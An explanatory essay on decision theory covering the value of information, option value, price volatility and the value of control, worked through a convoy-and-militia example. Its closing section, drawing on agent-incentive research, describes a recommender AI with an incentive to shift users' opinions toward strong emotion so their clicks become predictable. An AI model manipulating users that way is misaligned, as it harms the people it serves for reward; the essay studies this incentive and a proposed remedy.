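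Suppose an informant reports whether the south road is open, and is right 60% of the time whether it is open or closed. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the road is open. After a favorable report this rises to 0.6, and the south road is worth 68 tons. After an unfavorable report it falls to 0.4, and the south road is worth 52 tons. The convoy still goes south, because the north road is then worth 48.8 tons and the detour 50. The average of 68 and 52 is 60, the same as without the informant. The report reduces the agent's uncertainty about a variable relevant to its choice, but is worth nothing to the agent because the convoy goes south either way.

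The informant is useful only if he is right more than 62.5% of the time, because an unfavorable report then makes the agent change its route. Above that threshold, each additional percentage point of accuracy adds 0.64 tons to the value of his report, up to 24 tons, the value of a perfect view of the south road.

This gives the agent a motive to learn what might change its actions, which is much narrower than a wish for certainty. A staff officer who wanted every uncertainty on the map resolved before giving an order would spend a lot on reports that could not change the order.

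### When one source beats another for everyone

The value of a scout's report depends on the mission. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every mission. His answer is that someone with the first source must be able to imitate the second by leaving out information or adding random errors. For example, a scout who sees both roads can imitate one who sees only the north road by not reporting on the south road. He can also imitate a scout who makes random errors by deliberately misreporting, say, one time in ten.

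QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that this condition is equivalent to two others: every decision maker who updates beliefs correctly does at least as well with the first source as with the second, and the first source lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the second on every measure in a broad family. Entropy is only one of these measures, so a larger expected fall in entropy is not enough to establish the condition. Perez-Richet (2017), in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*, explains in more practical terms that better information in Blackwell's sense gives the agent more ways to match its acts to the state of the world.

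Blackwell's test often gives no ranking. It cannot rank the scout who sees only the north road against the scout who sees only the south road, because neither could reproduce the other's report from his own. The two are worth the same on the original mission. If the detour delivered 80 tons instead of 50, the southern scout would be worth 10 tons and the northern scout 6. If the detour still delivered 50 tons but a collapsed bridge closed the south road, the northern scout would be worth 15 and the southern scout 9. The southern scout's report removes more entropy in both cases, one bit compared with 0.88. An agent that chose scouts by how much entropy their reports remove would therefore hire the southern scout even when the bridge was down, and would deliver 6 fewer tons on average than with the northern scout.

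### Why earlier news is better

The scout can only report what has already happened. Suppose the convoy has to leave on Monday. If the militia draws lots for its position on Sunday, the scout can find it and the convoy delivers 90 tons on average. If the militia draws the same lots on Monday night, after the trucks have left but before they reach the roads, the scout has nothing to find and the average is 60. The militia's position is equally random in both cases, but the agent prefers the earlier draw.

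Economists call this a preference for early resolution of uncertainty. Strzalecki (2013) explains in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* that, under the standard model of expected discounted utility, an agent is indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved if it can't act on the news, and prefers early resolution if it can. He cites Spence and Zeckhauser (1972), *The Effect of the Timing of Consumption Decisions*, as a standard reference.

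A two-month example shows how much this can make an agent depart from what looks like ordinary expected utility. A town has 100 tons of grain. At the start of the second month, a ship will bring another 100 tons or nothing, with equal probability. The agent decides how much the town eats each month, and its utility is the sum of the square roots of the two months' consumption in tons.

If the agent learns now whether the ship is coming, it divides the total evenly, using 100 tons a month with the ship, for a utility of 20, or 50 a month without it, for a utility of 14.14. Its expected utility is 17.07. If it learns only when the ship is due, it has to choose the first month's ration before it knows. The best compromise is about 63.5 tons, which is too little if the ship comes and too much if it doesn't, and the expected utility is 16.83.

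The ship brings 50 tons on average, but the agent values the gamble with early news only as much as a guaranteed 45.7 tons, and the gamble with late news as much as a guaranteed 41.6. Of the 8.4-ton discount with late news, 4.3 tons come from the curvature of the agent's utility, as in the previous section, and 4.1 come from having to commit before the news arrives. If the grain would spoil after a month, the town would have to eat all 100 tons at once, so the agent would have nothing to decide and would be indifferent to when the news arrived.

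An observer who saw only the agent's choices among cargoes could wrongly conclude that it dislikes uncertainty in its own right, though its preferences over food eaten contain no such dislike. The agent ranks the late gamble and the guaranteed 41.6 tons equally. If its utility depended only on the cargo, it would therefore not mind a coin flip between them. But if it learns the result of the flip only when the ship is due, it values the flip slightly less, at about 41.5 tons, because the two prospects call for different rations and it can no longer plan for either.

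Economists call the ranking of cargoes an induced preference because it comes from the agent's plans for using them. Kreps and Porteus (1979) studied such rankings in *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and Induced Preferences*, and Machina (1984) in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*. The same reasoning applies to households. Ergin and Sarver (2012), in *Hidden Actions and Preferences for Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, give the example of someone who learns of a promotion years before the raise arrives and can start spending more at once. They also show that an apparently pointless preference for early news may reflect an action that the observer can't see. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) distinguish the planning value of early news about income from a purely psychological wish to know early what one will consume. A plain expected-utility maximizer can value early news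 only for its use in planning.

### Learning about the militia or restraining it

A commander who finds the militia unpredictable could send a scout, or he could put a garrison on the south road to keep the militia off it. Either way, he is less uncertain about the best route when the convoy leaves, but only the garrison restricts where the militia can go.

The table gives the expected delivery under three kinds of militia, before subtracting the cost of the scout or the garrison. In the second row, the militia never blocks both roads, and the odds between north and south are still five to three.

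| Militia's behavior | Neither | Scout | Garrison on south road |
|---|---|---|---|
| One road or both, at the original odds | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| Always exactly one road | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Always both roads | 50 | 50 | 100 |

When the militia always leaves one road open, the scout and the garrison achieve the same result, so the agent should choose whichever costs less. At the original odds, the garrison is better only if its cost exceeds the scout's by less than 10 tons. When the militia always blocks both roads, its behavior is perfectly predictable, so the scout is worthless, but the garrison is worth 50 tons. When the agent expects bad news that it could do nothing about, restraining the militia is worth more than learning its plans.

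The better choice also depends on how long the operation lasts. Suppose the scout uses 5 tons per trip, while the garrison takes 200 tons to set up and 2 per trip to supply. At the original odds, the scout leaves a net 85 tons per trip and the garrison leaves 98 after setup. The garrison's extra 13 tons per trip make up for the setup on the sixteenth trip, so scouts are better for a shorter operation. If the militia moved only once a month, one report could serve several convoys, and the garrison would take longer to overtake the scouts.

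Sometimes an agent can only predict or only control part of its environment. An army cannot control the weather, but a forecast may be easy to get. Conversely, scouts cannot report where a militia will be if the militia has not yet decided, but a garrison still works. The argument that militaries attack to reduce uncertainty therefore needs a premise about the resources each option takes, or about decisions the enemy has yet to make. If reconnaissance would do the same job with fewer resources, an agent that cared only about its mission would send scouts.

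Controlling part of the environment can also destroy information. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example in which an agent must decide whether to call the fire service and can check for smoke first. Its best plan has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent instead controls whether there is smoke, without knowing whether there is a fire, the expected utility falls to −23.2. The agent can then predict the smoke perfectly, so it can no longer learn anything about the fire from it.

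## Keeping options open, and why an adaptable agent can gain from volatility

Suppose the convoy no longer has to leave on a fixed day and can wait one day, though 5 tons will spoil in the heat. If a scout's report on both roads is certain to arrive before then, waiting delivers an average of 90 − 5 = 85 tons, compared with 60 for sending the trucks down the south road at once. If no report comes, the trucks take the south road a day late and deliver 55 tons on average. When the probability of a report is $p$, waiting delivers an average of $55 + 30p$ tons, which is more than 60 only if $p$ exceeds 1/6.

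Option value is the gain from keeping a later choice open until more is known. Here it is $30p$ tons. It exists only because the agent cannot undo a departure. If trucks on the road could turn around without loss, the agent would send them off today and redirect them when the report came in. Option value also depends on how reliable the report is. The informant who reports only on the south road would have to be right roughly 70% of the time before the agent would give up 5 tons to hear him.

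### Irreversible choices

Economists first worked this out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied choices that nobody can take back, such as Henry's case of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A planner can develop a piece of land now, later or never. Let $B_1$ be the benefit in the first period and $B_2$ the benefit in the second, with 1 for developed land and 0 for land left alone. The second benefit also depends on an unknown $\theta$, which the planner learns when the second period starts. The two choices are worth

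$$V_{\text{wait}} = B_1(0) + E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\big]$$

$$V_{\text{develop}} = B_1(1) + E\big[B_2(1,\theta)\big]$$

Only a planner who waits can choose the better option after learning $\theta$. A common shortcut, which Fisher admits to having used, is to replace the uncertain benefits with their averages and then pick the larger one. The last term for waiting then becomes $\max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$, which can understate the true value but never overstate it. Henry proved that planners who take this shortcut make irreversible choices more often than they should, even if they are risk-neutral.

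Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. A firm might consider a factory that costs 1,500 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with an interest rate of 10%. A widget sells for 200 this year and, from next year on, will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal probability. Building now gives an expected net gain of 700. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth 818 today. If the later price could only be 220 or 180, the firm would build in both cases, and waiting would be worth just 636. If it could be 350 or 50, waiting would be worth 1,068. Building now is worth 700 in all three cases, so a wider spread makes the opportunity more valuable and also gives the firm a stronger reason to wait. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Kellogg found that when Texas oil companies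 expected oil prices to be more volatile, they reduced their drilling by about as much as the theory prescribes.

Fisher argues that the two traditions measure the same thing, which is true when the decision maker would have waited even without the prospect of news. The convoy agent would not have waited, so the measures differ. Arrow and Fisher's measure compares waiting for a certain report with waiting with no report, which gives 85 − 55 = 30 tons. Dixit and Pindyck's compares having the option to wait with having to decide today, which gives 85 − 60 = 25 tons. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) also distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. An agent deciding how much to give up for the right to delay should use the lower figure.

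None of this favors delay in itself. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives over time whatever the planner does. If an agent can find out whether a road is open only by driving down it, the agent may learn a lot by sending one truck ahead and nothing by waiting. The case for caution is also weaker when the planner can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning still favors the more flexible choice if flexibility makes information more valuable, but that this can fail for a decision maker who strongly prefers to keep benefits steady over time.

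### Why a wider spread can help

An agent that can wait for news might still prefer the news to be about small differences. The convoy example shows otherwise. Suppose an open road now delivers 110 tons instead of 100, and a blocked one 10 instead of 20. For the south road, which is open half the time, this is a mean-preserving spread. An agent that must commit before it knows which roads are blocked still goes south and still expects 60 tons. An agent with a scout gets

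$$0.8 \times 110 + 0.2 \times 50 = 98$$

tons, up from 90. It collects the extra 10 tons whenever a road is open, and it avoids the loss on blocked roads by not using them. More generally, if an open road delivers $60 + x$ tons and a blocked one $60 - x$, the informed agent expects $58 + 0.8x$ for any $x$ of at least 10. Every extra ton of spread is worth 0.8 tons to it and nothing to the agent that commits early.

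The reason is the same convexity as in Ramsey's graph, but here the agent gains from a spread in the world rather than in its beliefs. Suppose the utility of each act is a straight line in some variable $X$. If the agent must act before seeing $X$, only the average of $X$ matters to it. If it sees $X$ first, it gets $\max_A U(A,X)$, the upper edge of the lines, which is convex. A mean-preserving spread of $X$ then never lowers its expected utility, and raises it if the wider range makes the agent change its act.

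When the spread widens, the standard deviation of the informed agent's deliveries also rises, from 20 tons to 24, yet the agent is better off. The militia is as hard to predict as before, since the odds of each position have not changed. Prices are a clearer example, because we can compare a constant price with one that varies.

### Unstable prices

Waugh (1944), in *Does the Consumer Benefit from Price Instability?*, argued that consumers do better with a varying price than with a price fixed at its average, because they can buy more when the good is cheap and less when it is expensive. Walter Oi showed in 1961 that competitive firms also earn more on average from varying prices, because they can produce more when prices are high and less when they are low.

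Economist Writing Every Day's *Uncertainty Increases Profits?* (2026) explains Oi's argument. It considers a firm that is too small to affect the price, has a marginal cost that rises with output, and chooses its output after seeing the price. Suppose that making $q$ units costs $q^2/2$. The firm then makes $p$ units at price $p$ and earns a profit of $p^2/2$, which is 50 at a steady price of 10. If the price is 5 half the time and 15 the other half, the profit is 12.5 or 112.5, an average of 62.5.

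The steady price has an entropy of zero and the varying one has an entropy of one bit. A profit-maximizing firm prefers the less predictable price, and it doesn't need to forecast that price, only to see it before setting output. If Oi's firm must set its output in advance, its best output is 10 and its expected profit is exactly 50, the same as at the steady price. Economist Writing Every Day is therefore wrong, in the case of Oi's firm, to say that a firm which sets output beforehand might still do better than under certainty. Friberg and Martensen show in *Variability and average profits* that the average profits of a firm like Oi's also rise with the variability of its input prices, and that the same holds for a firm that has to lower its own price to sell more.

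Taken together, the two results seem wrong, because everybody appears to gain from price instability. Suppose consumers buy $20 - p$ units at price $p$. At a steady price of 10, the market clears and consumers gain 50 in surplus, the value they get above what they pay. When the price alternates between 5 and 15, their surplus also averages 62.5, so they too appear to gain 12.5 per period.

Paul Samuelson objected to this in *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability* (1972). In a passage quoted in Newbery and Stiglitz (1982), *Risk Aversion, Supply Response, and the Optimality of Random Prices*, he wrote that "no bootstrap operation of manufactured price instability" could make both producers and consumers better off where competition would have led to stability. In the example, consumers want 15 units and firms make 5 when the price is 5, while consumers want 5 and firms make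 15 when the price is 15. Somebody has to buy the surplus 10 units at 15 and sell them later at 5, which on average loses 50 per period so that consumers and firms can gain a combined 25.

Newbery and Stiglitz object more generally that changing the spread of prices usually changes how much people produce and buy, and therefore changes the average price. The choice of average also matters. Waugh (1966), in *Consumer Aspects of Price Instability*, concluded that consumers lose if the price settles at or above the simple average and gain if it settles at or below the quantity-weighted average. In the example, the weighted average is 7.5 because consumers buy three times as much at the low price. They would prefer any steady price below about 8.8 to the unstable one.

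Samuelson's objection applies when someone has to produce the volatility and bear the resulting losses, not when an agent merely responds to volatility it did not create. The convoy agent should welcome roads that deliver either 110 tons or 10, but if it had to strip the escort from one day's convoy to strengthen another's, it would have to account for the effect on both convoys.

Instability can sometimes benefit even risk-averse people. Newbery and Stiglitz show that where farmers cannot insure themselves, a scheme to stabilize prices can hurt both farmers and consumers. Suppose a harvest is 80 tons in a dry year and 120 in a wet one, and the price is 15 in the dry year and 10 in the wet one. Farmers earn 1,200 either way. If a government uses a storage scheme to hold the price at 12, they earn 960 in the dry year and 1,440 in the wet one. Their average income is the same, but it now varies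 with the harvest. A proposal to make an environment more predictable therefore needs to specify which variable it would stabilize, because another may become less stable as a result.

### Investing before the price is known

Oi's firm can adjust all of its production after it sees the price, but real firms have to buy some of their equipment before they know it. Hartman (1972), in *The effects of price and cost uncertainty on investment*, and Abel (1983) found that more uncertain prices can lead such firms to invest more.

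Suppose a risk-neutral, competitive firm doubles its output when it doubles its machines and workers. The faster it buys or sells machines, the more each change costs per machine. It chooses its machines before it knows the price of its output and hires workers afterwards. If output is $\sqrt{KL}$ for $K$ machines and $L$ workers, and the wage is 1, then with the most profitable number of workers each machine earns $p^2/4$ after wages, where $p$ is the price. That is 25 at a steady price of 10, but an average of 31.25 if the price is equally likely to be 5 or 15. The firm therefore buys more machines when the price is volatile. If it also had to hire workers before knowing the price, volatility would not make a machine more valuable.

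The result does not cover every kind of increase in price volatility. Abel (1985) showed in *A Stochastic Model of Investment, Marginal q and the Market Value* that scaling up the random part of one price can raise or lower investment, depending on how that price moves with the others. If wages tend to rise with the selling price, the firm gains less when that price is high.

In *On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (1991), Ricardo Caballero found that uncertainty still raises investment when selling machines is costlier than buying them, as long as competition is perfect and returns to scale are constant. Under those conditions, an extra machine bought today does not reduce what the next one earns, so the firm has little reason to fear owning too many. When the firm has market power, each extra machine lowers the return on the rest. If selling is also expensive, the firm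 buys fewer machines at first to avoid being left with too many, and more uncertainty can then reduce investment. Caballero concedes that he assumes perfect competition partly for ease of exposition. In a strictly competitive industry with irreversible investment, rivals would enter whenever prices were high and cap the gains, so a wider spread of prices would not leave the average price unchanged.

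Studies of whole economies are weak evidence about the effects of a pure mean-preserving spread, because uncertainty usually rises alongside bad news. In *Fluctuations in Uncertainty*, Bloom (2013) reviews studies that link higher uncertainty to lower investment, hiring and output in the short run, though some evidence suggests that it encourages research and development. In Bloom's simulations, firms facing a burst of uncertainty pause hiring and investment, and output drops, recovers and then overshoots. But all but one of the 17 jumps in uncertainty that Bloom identified between 1962 and 2008 came with bad news about growth. A war that makes prices harder to predict, for example, also makes people poorer.

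### What cancels or reverses the gain

The table shows when the convoy agent gains from volatility. Each row gives its expected delivery before and after the spread widens. In the rows where rerouting reduces delivery, the agent plans for the south road and loses 50 tons if it changes course after the scout reports.

| Agent's situation | Roads deliver 100 or 20 | Roads deliver 110 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
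| Commits before the report | 60 | 60 |
| Has the report before leaving | 90 | 98 |
| Has the report, but rerouting costs 50 tons | 69 | 75 |
| Commits early, and the town can use only 100 tons | 60 | 55 |
| Has the report, and the town can use only 100 tons | 90 | 90 |
| Has the report, no detour, and the town can use only 100 tons | 84 | 82 |

Adjustment costs shrink the gain but don't reverse it, and the gain disappears only when rerouting loses 100 tons. Caballero likewise found that adjustment costs alone are not enough to reverse the gain. A slow response also shrinks it. If the trucks can act on the report only a quarter of the time, because the militia has usually moved again, the wider spread adds 2 tons instead of 8. An agent that commits in advance gains nothing from the wider spread.

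Volatility is harmful only if the payoff is concave. A town that can use only 100 tons gains nothing from the better days and still suffers on the worse ones, unless the agent can take a detour to avoid them. In *Consumer's Surplus, Price Instability, and Consumer Welfare*, Schmitz, Shalit and Turnovsky (1980) show that a consumer's preference for unstable prices depends on how demand responds to price and income, the good's share of the budget, and how risk-averse the consumer is. Someone who spends most of a small income on bread has good reason to want a stable bread price.

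Volatility never benefits an agent whose mission is to match a moving target. Suppose a depot should stock exactly what the town will need, and the loss is the square of the mismatch. The depot holds 60 tons, the usual need, but the need is now equally likely to be 40 or 80. An agent that can adjust its stock freely after learning the need has no loss, just as it would if the need never changed. If it cannot adjust the stock, it loses 400. If adjusting adds a loss equal to the square of the amount moved, the agent does best to move 10 tons, half the mismatch, losing 100 on the move and 100 on the remaining mismatch. It then dislikes volatility even with perfect information, because adjusting adds a loss and no match can be better than exact. Much military supply work is probably closer to this than to choosing between roads.

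### Flexibility or a fixed environment

An agent that can adapt will sometimes refuse stability. Oi's firm would turn down a free offer to hold its price at 10, and would pay up to 12.5 per period to keep the price unstable. Fixing the price at its average would remove the high prices along with the low ones, and the firm already limits the damage from low prices by cutting output.

Fixing the environment can also use up options when the agent chooses how to fix it. The garrison that keeps the militia off the south road takes 200 tons to set up, and then leaves the agent 13 tons per trip better off than a scout would. Suppose the operation will last 10 trips with probability 0.7 and 40 trips with probability 0.3, and the agent will find out which after the tenth. A planner who takes Henry's shortcut uses the average of 19 trips, computes a gain of 19 × 13 − 200 = 47 tons from the garrison,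 and sets it up at once. An agent that uses scouts for ten trips and builds the garrison only if the operation continues has an expected gain of 0.3 × (30 × 13 − 200) = 57 tons, so building at once is a mistake even though it is better on average than never building.

Control conflicts with flexibility here because the agent can't get the 200 tons back, but some forms of control don't require such a commitment. Suppose the agent could hire guards for the south road at 12 tons per trip and dismiss them at any time. It would then clear 88 tons per trip, 3 more than with scouts. Hiring guards for the first ten trips and building the garrison only for a long operation would gain 87 tons over using scouts throughout. An agent choosing how to restrain the militia should therefore consider how hard each method would be to undo, as well as how well it works.

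But an unstable environment can also destroy the options that make volatility useful. Suppose there is a chance $h$ that raiders burn the trucks on the night the agent waits for its report, and the town gets nothing. Waiting is then worth $85(1-h)$, and the agent leaves at once if $h$ is above 0.29. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* describes a commercial equivalent, in which a competitor can arrive at random and take part of a firm's market, so the firm has a reason to invest earlier.

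With $h$ at 0.2, the agent would give up as much as 17 tons for a depot guard that makes the trucks safe, because the guard raises the value of waiting from 68 to 85. It would give up nothing to narrow the difference between an open road and a blocked one, and would lose 8 tons if somebody narrowed it from 110 and 10 to 100 and 20. The agent has reason to keep its trucks, fuel and communications dependable so that it can take advantage of whatever happens on the roads.

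## Setting a variable instead of predicting it: the value of control

A garrison that reliably keeps the militia off the south road raises the convoy's average delivery from 60 tons to 100. Decision analysts call this 40-ton gain the value of control. Shachter and Heckerman's *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, following work by James Matheson in 1990, defines it as the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain variable in the best possible way. Howard's clairvoyant, who can see where the militia is but can't move it, is worth only 30 tons.

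Analysts compute both figures from an influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem. *Sequential Decisions*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, explains the conventions. Ovals stand for uncertain variables, rectangles for decisions and a diamond for utility. An arrow into an oval means that the variable's probabilities depend on the variable or decision where the arrow starts. An arrow into the diamond means that utility depends on that variable or decision. An arrow from an oval into a rectangle means that the agent will know the variable's value when it decides.

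The convoy's diagram has an oval for the militia's position, a rectangle for the route and a diamond for the tonnage. Arrows run from the position and the route to the tonnage. Hiring a scout adds an arrow from the position to the route. Hiring the wizard turns the oval into a rectangle. The value of each change is the increase in the highest expected utility the agent can achieve.

### How much of the value comes from knowing

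Ezawa (2013), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, derives both figures from the same list. For each value $x$ of the variable, let $V(x)$ be the best expected utility the agent could get if it knew that $x$ was the case. For the militia, $V$ is 100 tons when only the north road is blocked, 100 when only the south road is, and 50 when both are. Compared with the 60 tons the agent expects at the start, these are changes of +40, +40 and −10. The value of information is the average of the changes, weighted by probability:

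$$0.5 \times 40 + 0.3 \times 40 + 0.2 \times (-10) = 30$$

The value of control is the largest of them, 40, because the wizard can choose the position and the clairvoyant has to take what comes. If $V_0$ is the agent's best expected utility at the start, the value of control therefore has two parts:

$$\max_x V(x) - V_0 = \Big[\sum_x P(x)V(x) - V_0\Big] + \Big[\max_x V(x) - \sum_x P(x)V(x)\Big]$$

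The first bracket is the gain from knowing the variable, and the second is the gain from improving the odds. Only the first has to do with predictability. For the convoy, the second bracket is 10 tons, because the wizard removes a 0.2 probability that both roads are blocked, which would have reduced the delivery by 50 tons.

Ezawa takes another example from Matheson. A space agency can send a lander to Mars or Venus, and the probability of success is 0.6 for either planet. Success is worth 50 on Mars and 100 on Venus, and failure is worth 10 on Mars and −10 on Venus. The agency should choose Venus, which has an expected value of 56. If it knew in advance that the mission would fail, it would gain 20 by choosing Mars instead, so information is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8. Control is worth 44, because guaranteeing success on Venus raises the expected value from 56 to 100.

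| Case | Value of control | From knowing | From improving the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy, original odds | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Militia always blocks exactly one road | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Militia always blocks both roads | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Mars or Venus | 44 | 8 | 36 |

An agency that paid the wizard's full price to make its landings more predictable would be paying mostly for successful landings.

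The split starts from the original odds and can change if the odds improve first. If the wizard secretly shifted all the probability of a double blockade to a blockade of the north road alone, an uninformed agent would deliver 76 tons on average, and a scout would add only 24. Counting knowledge first has the advantage of measuring what the agent would gain if the militia became easier to predict but otherwise behaved as it does now.

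Improving the odds can even make the militia less predictable. Suppose it always blocks both roads, and the agent can bribe it to pick one by a secret coin toss and leave that one open. The entropy of the militia's position rises from zero to one bit. The convoy's average delivery rises from 50 tons to 60, so the agent would give up as much as 10 tons per trip for the less predictable militia.

### Fixing a value or choosing a response

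Shachter and Heckerman distinguish the value of control from the value of do, which is named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for interventions. The value of do is how much it is worth to force a variable to its single best value, while the value of control is how much it is worth to choose how the variable responds to its causes. The two values are equal for the militia's position because it has no causes in the convoy's diagram.

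They differ for a variable that the agent uses as a signal. Shachter and Heckerman describe a firm that chooses its inventory after seeing a forecast of demand. Forcing the forecast to read "highest demand" would not change demand, so the value of do is zero. The firm would gain if the forecast followed demand more closely. If the forecast can take as many values as demand can, the wizard can make it perfect, and controlling it is worth as much as clairvoyance about demand. Similarly, the informant who reports on the south road is right 60% of the time. Forcing him to report that the road is open is worth nothing to the convoy agent, but making his reports always accurate is worth 24 tons.

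Learning that a variable has a good value is different from setting it to that value. Someone who could choose to pay no income tax would be richer, but someone who learns that she will pay none has probably lost her job. Ezawa's method, which treats learning a value and setting it as the same thing, gives the right answer when the variable has no causes, or when its causes affect the objective only through it. The militia's position meets the first condition. Income tax meets neither, because it depends on income, which also affects how much a person has to spend.

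### When control destroys information

Poole and Mackworth's fire-alarm example, in which controlling smoke left the agent worse off, contains both kinds of variable. The agent can check for smoke and may also receive a report that people are leaving the building. People leave when the alarm sounds, and either a fire or tampering can set it off. Checking for smoke costs 20, calling the fire department costs 200, and failing to call when there is a fire costs 5,000.

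*The Value of Information and Control* gives the figures for several changes to this problem.

| Change | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| None | −22.6 |
| Agent knows about tampering before it calls | −21.3 |
| Agent knows about tampering before it checks and before it calls | −20.9 |
| Agent controls tampering | −20.7 |
| Agent controls smoke and can see whether there is a fire | −2.0 |
| Agent controls smoke and cannot see whether there is a fire | −23.2 |

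Controlling tampering is worth 1.9, of which 1.7 comes from knowing whether tampering has occurred and 0.2 from preventing it. Poole and Mackworth suggest using the value of control to decide how much security guards would be worth. By these figures, a sensor that detected tampering would be worth almost as much as the guards.

The value of controlling smoke is harder to isolate. An agent that controls smoke and sees the fire gains 20.6 in expected utility, but Poole and Mackworth attribute the whole gain to seeing the fire. The agent then calls only when there is a fire, and its remaining expected loss of 2.0 is the utility lost by calling times the 1% probability of fire. If the agent can't see the fire, controlling smoke lowers its expected utility by 0.6, because it can no longer use smoke as evidence of fire.

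An agent that could choose how smoke responds to fire would do better. It would make smoke appear exactly when there is a fire, so checking would be a perfect test. Even if it checked every time, its expected cost would be 22, with 20 for the check and 2 for calls. Control in Shachter and Heckerman's sense is therefore worth at least 0.6, while fixing the smoke regardless of whether there is a fire loses 0.6.

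According to Poole and Mackworth, control never has negative value if the agent sees all of the variable's causes when it sets the variable and remembers them afterwards. It can then imitate the old mechanism, for instance by making smoke as often as a fire would have, and do no worse than before. Control also does no harm to an agent that is free to leave the variable alone, provided it understands what it would lose by interfering.

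Such a loss is easy to miss in practice. Suppose villagers always know which roads the militia has blocked and stay off them, so the agent can infer the militia's position from the traffic and deliver 90 tons on average. A commander who dislikes disorder then imposes a curfew that clears both roads of civilians. Traffic becomes perfectly predictable, but the agent can no longer use it to locate the militia, so deliveries fall back to 60 tons.

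### Side effects and imperfect control

The wizard's price is also based on the assumption that he changes only the variable he is asked to change. Shachter and Heckerman call an intervention direct if all its other effects pass through that variable. They illustrate the danger of side effects with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. Their everyday example is a system upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones.

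A garrison can have the same problem. Suppose its heavy vehicles damage the south road so much that the road delivers only 85 tons when open. The garrison is then worth 25 tons per trip, less than a perfect scout, even though it controls the militia as firmly as before.

Real control is also less reliable than a wizard's. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations*, by David and James Matheson, warns that somewhat imperfect control can be worth little even when perfect control would be worth a lot. Suppose the militia always tries to block both roads, and the south road stays open only if all ten of the garrison's guard posts hold. The convoy delivers 100 tons by that road if it stays open and 20 if it doesn't. If the posts are sure to hold, the garrison is worth 50 tons, because the agent would otherwise take the detour and deliver 50. If each post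 holds independently with probability 0.95, the south road delivers 67.9 tons on average and the garrison is worth 17.9. At 0.9 the average is 47.9 tons, so the agent takes the detour and the garrison is worth nothing.

### When an agent has a reason to use its control

An agent may highly value control that it cannot exercise. The convoy agent would give up 40 tons to control the militia, but its choice of route does not affect the militia. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives one test for whether control would be useful and another for whether the agent's decision can provide it. Both tests use only the arrows of an influence diagram in which every arrow stands for a causal effect.

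The first test leaves out any arrow into the decision from an observation that the agent could ignore without loss. Control of a variable can have positive value only if a chain of the remaining arrows leads from the variable to the utility. The militia's position passes this test because it has an arrow to the tonnage.

The second test is for an instrumental control incentive, which requires a chain from the decision through the variable to the utility. The militia's position fails this test when the decision is which route to take. It would pass if an informant at the depot told the militia which road the trucks were taking, because the agent would then have to consider how its choice of route affected the militia. It also passes when the decision is whether to set up a garrison.

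In the formal definition, an agent with observations $o$ has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy and some possible decision $d$,

$$E[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq E[U \mid o]$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ alone behaved as though the agent had chosen $d$. The agent has the incentive if its choice would still affect utility through $X$ alone. An effect on a variable that doesn't affect utility doesn't count, even if every optimal policy has that effect.

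The incentive can't exist without the chain, whatever the probabilities and utilities. The chain guarantees only that some choice of these numbers would create the incentive, so the incentive may be absent in a particular case. A garrison, for example, has the required chain to the tonnage but makes no difference if the militia never goes near the south road. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests cannot compare the strength of incentives. A planner can see from the arrows that the agent might want to control the militia, but needs the probabilities and tonnages to find out whether the agent would pay for a garrison.

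The second test corrected an earlier approach. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) held that an agent had an incentive to intervene on any variable that would be useful to control, even if the agent couldn't influence it. By that standard, an agent could have an incentive to weaken gravity. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) objected that this overstated the incentives that shape an agent's decisions.

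The 2019 paper distinguishes control for information from direct control, which the later test does not. Its example is an app that recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on a step count. Better firmware in the step counter would help only by giving the app better information, while getting the user to exercise more would improve fitness directly. Seeing dirty gym clothes would be useful because they are evidence of exercise, but dirtying them would not make anyone fitter.

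This distinction resembles the one between knowing the odds and improving them, but the two don't always match. The arrow from the militia's position to the tonnage bypasses the choice of route, so control of the militia would count as direct under the 2019 paper's classification, even though a scout could still provide 30 of the 40 tons.

Two of the examples concern AI systems that might make people or events more predictable. In the 2021 paper, a system recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions. A more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, in which case the system could earn more by showing posts that stir up strong feelings. Making the user predictable would be useful to the system only as a way to get more clicks.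 Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions.

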